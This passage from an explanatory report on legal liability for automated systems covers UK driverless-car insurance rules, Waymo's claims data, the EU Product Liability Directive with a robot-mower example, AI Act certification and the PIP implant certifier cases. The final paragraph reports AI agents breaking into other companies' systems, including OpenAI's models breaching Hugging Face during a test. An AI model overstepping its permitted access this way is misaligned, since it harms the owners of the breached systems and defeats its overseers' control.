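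For the motorway crash, the insurer would also want to know which software version the car was running, whether the owner had skipped an update, what the sensors detected, and when the car prompted the person to take over. The authorised company, which the insurer may want to sue, will hold most of this information. The 2024 Act allows the government to require data sharing with insurers, but does not itself give insurers a right to the data. If the regulations leave out a useful record, the insurer may have to ask a court for it.

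### Mercedes-Benz and Drive Pilot

A manufacturer can also offer to take responsibility even if no statute requires it. In March 2022, Mercedes-Benz promised to accept "full legal responsibility" whenever its Drive Pilot system was active, according to a Road & Track report quoted by Nelson and Niehaus (2022). Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, so the driver can read or watch a film in certain conditions but must take over when prompted.

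*Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars* reported that Mercedes would accept responsibility for crashes caused by faults in the technology, but not for those caused by a driver's failure to take proper care. The car gave the driver ten seconds' warning to take over. Mercedes' responsibility ended when the driver took control, and the company would not be liable if the driver failed to do so in time.

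Manufacturers are generally liable for defective cars anyway. Mercedes-Benz describes German liability as shared between the driver, the vehicle's keeper and the manufacturer, and says it "depends on the individual case". Nelson and Niehaus, two American lawyers, call the commitment "practically illusory" for US consumers and insurers. The commitment helped victims much less than the British rule did, because somebody still had to show that the technology was at fault.

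Liability matters most during the handover from the car to the driver. At 95 km/h, the highest speed at which Drive Pilot worked, a car travels about 264 metres in ten seconds. A driver absorbed in a film may need most of that time to understand the traffic. If the car crashes after eight seconds, the cause could be the software, the driver's slow response or both. Matthew Avery of the insurers' research centre Thatcham Research said insurers would need data showing who was in control. Even with perfect data, somebody must decide whether the driver responded quickly enough.

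In the United States, Mercedes's Drive Pilot worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. The California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, also excluded city streets, construction zones and heavy rain. Mercedes-Benz (2024) announced approval for 95 km/h on German motorways, with prices starting at €5,950. These limits made it easier for Mercedes to accept liability but gave customers less reason to buy the system.

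A company will offer a voluntary transfer of liability only as long as it finds the product worth selling. Mercedes has since dropped Drive Pilot from its new cars. Dnistran reported its withdrawal in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, and heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* says that too few customers were willing to pay for it. The replacement handles more kinds of road, including city streets, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing another Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, but the company has not said when it will go on sale. BMW is also discontinuing its Level 3 system this year, according to S&P Global (2026).

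### What Waymo's insurance claims show

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, runs its own cars with nobody in the driving seat, so it has no private driver to blame. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with it on two studies of liability claims, which are claims by other people for injuries or damaged property. Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had driven 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix without a bodily injury claim, compared with about four expected for human drivers over the same distance.

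Di Lillo and colleagues followed this with *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), which covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's claims with Swiss Re's records for private cars, adjusted for where the cars were driven. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with about 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26. A second comparison used only newer human-driven cars with modern safety features.

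The table gives the reductions, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of claims. The calculation treats the claims as independent and the human rates as exact.

| Type of claim | Compared with | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Property damage | All drivers | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | All drivers | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| Property damage | Newer cars | 86% | 73% to 94% |
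| Bodily injury | Newer cars | 90% | 64% to 99% |

The differences are too large to be chance, but employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study, and both companies have a commercial interest in insurable driverless cars. The comparison also cannot match every road, hour and weather condition. Waymo's cameras may help it defeat doubtful claims that a human driver would have had to pay, which would lower its claim rate without preventing any crashes. But human drivers sometimes settle minor collisions privately, so their claim rate may be too low.

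Other measures show smaller reductions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a study from outside Waymo, counted crashes of every severity in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and human Uber drivers had 15.5, but Waymo had driven only about a million miles, so the difference could easily be chance. Waymo's cars may therefore be much better at avoiding serious crashes than minor ones, many of which other drivers cause.

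A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered many more miles (56.7 million) but measured crashes instead of insurance claims. It found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than among human drivers. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, but nobody appears to have published a claims study at that distance. If its claim rates had stayed the same, 200 million miles would produce about 16 bodily injury claims, compared with about 206 for human drivers, and the confidence interval for the reduction would narrow to between 87% and 96%. Even 200 million miles are too few to estimate the effect on deaths reliably, since American drivers have only about 2.4 fatalities over that distance.

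The human rate in these studies includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Britain's draft safety principles set a higher standard by requiring an authorised car to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" driver. Results from sunny American cities would not settle whether Waymo meets that standard in London.

### Whether liability made the cars safer

Studies comparing Waymo's software with human drivers provide evidence that its cars crash less, but they don't show whether liability or insurance made the cars safer. To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would need to compare similar driverless cars under different liability rules, and Waymo has been liable for its cars throughout.

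*Initial Indications* allows a rough comparison between Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors that also ran driverless cars in San Francisco. Cruise's cars had about 59 to 64 crashes per million miles, more than four times Waymo's rate. Cruise had driven only about 727,000 miles, and its cars may have worked in busier conditions. But both companies operated under the same liability law, so something other than that law must explain much of the difference.

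Waymo had other reasons to be careful. It could lose its permits and passengers after a serious crash. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. Liability may have added to this pressure, but the claims studies cannot show how much, and the record of cyber insurance is a reason not to assume that insurers contributed much of it.

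### Could the same approach work for an office agent?

British law can move responsibility for driving because the task is well defined, motorists already have to buy insurance, the car can log who was in control, and one company answers for the system. These conditions may not all hold for a general office agent that reads a firm's email, edits contracts and pays invoices.

A car's authorisation specifies where and in what conditions it may drive itself, and its safety record per mile can be compared with that of millions of human drivers. The office agent's user, by contrast, might give it a new kind of task every hour, and nobody has a reliable human error rate for "handle my inbox". A regulator could authorise the agent for one task, such as paying invoices below £1,000 to approved suppliers, but that would make it a much narrower product.

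Compulsory insurance for AI agents would also have to cover different losses from motor insurance, which mainly protects strangers from injury and property damage. If an agent pays a £40,000 invoice twice, the loss is purely financial and falls on the firm that chose to use it. The case for compulsory cover is stronger where an agent can seriously harm outsiders. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, together with stricter oversight of AI agents. They would consider easing liability for technologies that are demonstrably safer, possibly including future driverless cars.

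The office agent can log its actions as thoroughly as a car can, but the log may not show who was in control. The employee and the agent may share control for hours, without the defined moment of handover that a car has. An employee might ask for a contract, change two clauses, let the agent revise a third and approve the result without reading it. The vendor could get a clearer record by requiring a separate approval before each payment, but an employee who has to approve 200 payments a day will probably stop checking them.

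The requirement for one accountable company is the part of driverless car law that a legislature could most easily apply to AI agents. It could make the agent's vendor register, hold enough money or insurance, and take responsibility for every update. But a vendor that rents its model from another company does not control that model, and the customer decides which files and accounts the agent can reach. The vendor would need the right to test model updates before they took effect and to refuse connections it considered unsafe, so model providers and customers would both have to give up some control.

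The refund agent is more like a driverless car than the general office agent is, because it makes one kind of decision, its errors can be counted, and a log can record whether an employee intervened. A law could make an insurer pay the shopper first and recover the money from the vendor later. For an $80 refund, though, handling the claim would probably cost more than the refund, so making the retailer pay the shopper directly would be cheaper.

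## European product liability and certification of AI

Britain's 2018 Act lets the victim of a driverless car claim from an insurer without showing that anyone was careless. From December 9, 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will let people harmed by software of any kind claim from the companies that made the product, also without showing carelessness. The directive replaces a law from 1985. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

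The Directive's published text applied the new rules to products marketed "after 9 December 2026". A correction brought the start forward by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products marketed before then stay under the old rules, but a software update that substantially changes one later could bring it under the new rules, because the Directive treats the changed product as new.

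### Software as a product

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or customers use it through the cloud, which settles a long dispute among lawyers. Anyone who develops software commercially, including an AI provider, counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

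The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it may be unclear whether it covers harmful advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. If the invented refund agent told a shopper that her faulty heater was safe to use, the agent's maker could argue that she had merely relied on bad information, and she could reply that defective software had generated it. No court has yet decided the question.

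### The losses that count

Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work.

The Directive therefore does not cover most of the refund agent's failures, although other laws may apply. Wrongly refusing an $80 refund causes a purely financial loss, leaking an address breaches privacy, and refusing requests written in Spanish may be discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

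### An injury from a robot mower

Suppose a German company sells a robot mower that uses software from a 20-person firm to recognise people and animals. After an update, the software fails to recognise a foot in long grass, and the mower injures a visiting neighbour who works as a freelance photographer.

| Loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---:|---|
| Her treatment, lost income, and pain and suffering | €76,000 | Yes, though national law decides on pain and suffering |
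| Her phone, used for work and privately | €1,000 | Yes |
| Recovering family photos from the phone | €3,000 | Yes |
| A camera she uses only for work | €4,000 | No |
| Profit lost by a wedding agency that had booked her | €15,000 | No |
| The mower | €2,000 | No |

The photographer can recover her own lost fees because they result from her injury. The agency also lost money because of the accident, but it is a business and its loss is purely financial.

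She can sue the mower company, the software firm or both, and either can owe her the full €80,000. She has no contract with them, and even if she did, the Directive would stop them from using it to limit what they owe her. The timing of the update is no defence, because makers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. They would also owe the full amount if a hacker had exploited a security flaw that made the mower defective.

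If the mower came from a maker outside the EU, she could sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither existed, she could sue the company that stored and dispatched the mower. A shop would be liable only if no responsible company in the EU could be identified and the shop failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

The company that compensates the victim can then seek recourse against the other liable company under national law. The Directive bars contracts that limit a victim's rights, but it does not stop businesses from agreeing liability caps between themselves. It also expressly lets a small software maker and the company integrating its software agree that the integrator will not seek recourse against the maker. To qualify, the software maker must have fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no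 more than €10 million. These figures normally include linked companies.

| Situation | Mower company bears | Software firm bears |
|---|---:|---:|
| The software firm is wholly responsible and owes full recourse | €0 | €80,000 |
| The same, but a valid contract caps recourse at €30,000 | €50,000 | €30,000 |
| The same, but the mower company has waived recourse | €80,000 | €0 |
| The defect came from the mower's design or the mower company's instructions | €80,000 | €0 |
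| The mower company has waived recourse but is insolvent | €0 | €80,000 |

In the last case, the waiver does not protect the software firm because the photographer never agreed to it. The table leaves out insurance, which could pay either company's share.

### Proving that software was defective

Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that consumers often can't work out which fault in a complex product caused their injury. The Directive keeps the burden of proof on them but lightens it.

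The photographer first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the history of the update, and to present it in an understandable form. The court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

The court will presume that the mower was defective if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the mower did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A missing log can be enough for this presumption if the law required the mower to keep one. If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of such a defect, the court will also presume that the defect caused the injury.

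She may still be unable to explain why the software missed her foot. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suing the mower company is usually simpler for the claimant because the company is liable for defects in the components it builds in, so she doesn't have to show which one failed. To hold the software firm liable, she must connect the defect to that firm's component.

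Makers still have a defence that could matter for AI. They are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. The maker's own ignorance is not enough. A maker that keeps updating its software must keep up with new research, because the product stays under its control.

### Uneven national implementation

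A directive sets goals that each country must meet by passing its own laws. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until November 12, but the government had not introduced a bill in parliament by December 4.

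A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ in places. Finland will make companies liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany generally lets companies use this as a defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for helping claimants who struggle to prove a defect. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this lower threshold, so the Court of Justice may have to decide.

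### The burden on small component makers

The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, warned in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the country's draft product liability law would raise costs for manufacturers, especially component makers, because it eases the rules of proof and removes the ceiling on liability for personal injury. The industry federation BDI also objected to the law's wider scope, which includes software, in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026).

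Damages can be large for a small supplier. If the software firm charges €5 for each of 10,000 mowers, it earns €50,000, which is less than one injury like the photographer's would cost. If each mower had a one in 100,000 chance of causing such an injury, the expected loss across all the mowers would be only €8,000, but the firm would need insurance to survive an actual injury claim.

Joint liability adds to this because the firm may have to pay for another company's fault. Suppose a court finds the software firm 60% responsible and the mower company 40%. If the mower company is insolvent, the software firm must pay the photographer the full €80,000, including the mower company's €32,000 share.

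Without joint liability, the photographer would bear that €32,000 herself. She would also have to show a court how much each company contributed, though she chose neither and can't see their contract. The companies can investigate the fault, buy insurance and agree in advance who will pay. The case for joint liability is stronger on this point, and even the Bundesrat called the Directive largely a sensible update.

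The permitted waiver is a weaker solution to the small firm's problem, because a large manufacturer has little reason to give up recourse unless it badly needs the software or pays less for it. The waiver also reduces the software firm's incentive to prevent defects, though it gives the manufacturer more reason to test the component before installing it.

Nobody can yet know whether the new rules will prevent injuries. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that lost sales and safety regulation already give makers of widely sold products strong reasons to be careful, and noted that studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines had not found clear safety gains from product liability. The European Commission must evaluate the Directive by December 2030, including its costs and benefits and the availability of insurance. The Bundesrat wants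 Germany to start watching for problems before then.

### Certification under the AI Act

Product liability applies after an injury, whereas the EU's AI Act requires checks before a company sells a "high-risk" system. These systems include stand-alone tools for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, and safety components in some regulated products, such as lifts.

The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements on areas such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider does this itself by examining its own quality system and technical documents. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. A buyer who sees the mark may wrongly assume that an outside body has certified the product.

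Some AI systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or an official substitute. AI inside a regulated product normally goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

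European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, regulators start by assuming that a system that meets it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier, doesn't create this presumption by itself.

The standards are late. In July 2026, Data Protection Report (2026) described them as still to come, and none appears to have been listed since. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly for this reason, through a regulation that entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Product Liability Directive will therefore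 have applied for almost a year by the earlier date.

### Why a conforming product can still be defective

Suppose the mower's software had met a harmonised standard that required testing on 1,000 images of feet on short grass. Regulators would presume that it complied with the requirements covered by the standard. A court could still find it defective because people also use mowers on long grass, and under the Directive a product must be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, as well as being as safe as the law requires.

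A court must consider, among other circumstances, whether the product complied with safety rules. Compliance may help the maker, but it does not create a presumption that the product was safe. If the product broke a relevant mandatory rule, however, the court presumes that it was defective.

Compliance with legal requirements is a defence for a maker only if those requirements caused the defect, for example by forcing it to install a dangerous part. A harmonised standard would rarely qualify because using one is normally voluntary. European law therefore protects makers less than the American defences for companies that follow a recognised framework, but it leaves them a financial reason to deal with dangers the standard does not cover.

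### The PIP breast implants

The best-known European dispute over a certifier's liability concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. By 2010, when French inspectors exposed the fraud, hundreds of thousands of women in many countries had received PIP implants. Some implants ruptured, and many women had theirs removed.

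PIP went into liquidation, and a court later sent its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison. PIP's insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. Women looking for someone able to pay compensation turned to TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body whose approval of PIP's quality system had allowed the company to put the CE mark on its implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. It argued that the rules required neither and that PIP had deceived it too, because employees hid the industrial silicone before inspections.

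Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical device rules required. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

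The Court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients, but it left national law to decide whether a careless body owes those patients compensation. Schmitt lost when her case returned to Germany, because the courts found no warning signs that should have made TÜV Rheinland look further. In a 2020 case over PIP implants, the same German court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

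French courts went further, though their rulings conflicted. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million in interim compensation to 20,000 other women, or €3,000 each. France's highest civil court overturned the 2015 ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. The finding covered only the later years of the fraud, so women who had received implants earlier lost their claims.

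### When a certifier owes the victims anything

The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar businesses liable, but not certifiers. Someone injured by a certified product must therefore rely on national law to claim against the certifier, and normally has to prove that the certifier was careless.

The PIP cases suggest that a victim must show that the certifier owed a duty to people like her under national law, that it did less than its role required, and that a proper check would have exposed the problem in time. TÜV Rheinland's liability in France therefore depended partly on when each woman received her implants.

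The kind of loss can also matter, because English courts are more willing to protect a person from injury than a business from losses it could have insured or dealt with by contract. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), Britain's highest court held that an organisation that had inspected a ship did not owe a duty of care to the owners of cargo lost when the ship sank. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), however, an English appeal court held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it.

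A company could deceive an AI certifier much as PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, for instance by submitting one model for testing and selling another. A notified body that ignored complaints or logs suggesting a switch would struggle to defend itself if a court applied the reasoning in *Schmitt* to the AI Act. It is uncertain whether a court would, because *Schmitt* interpreted an older law on medical devices. After the PIP scandal, the EU required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. If a body neglects such a duty, a victim can use that to show carelessness.

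Victims of AI hiring tools and most other stand-alone systems will usually have no notified body to sue, because the provider assesses its own system. Voluntary certificates such as AIUC-1 give victims a weaker argument than PIP's patients had, since no statute makes the certifier part of a system for protecting the public. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state covers them, but the insurance pays only if the body is liable. Making certifiers liable more often would give them more reason to check carefully, and the audit trials suggest that incentives can improve checking. But certifiers would also charge more or refuse difficult products.

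### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims, which can cover some losses that the Product Liability Directive does not. Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully rejects a qualified applicant because of her age. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help her because she has no physical injury or damaged property. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. She would still have had to prove a company's fault, but the court could then, in some cases, have presumed that this fault caused the tool's decision.

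The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and it gives the rejected applicant no new right to compensation.

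Recent break-ins by AI agents have strengthened calls for a new liability law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) links them to the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is sold. Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test, because the Directive compensates only individuals, not companies.
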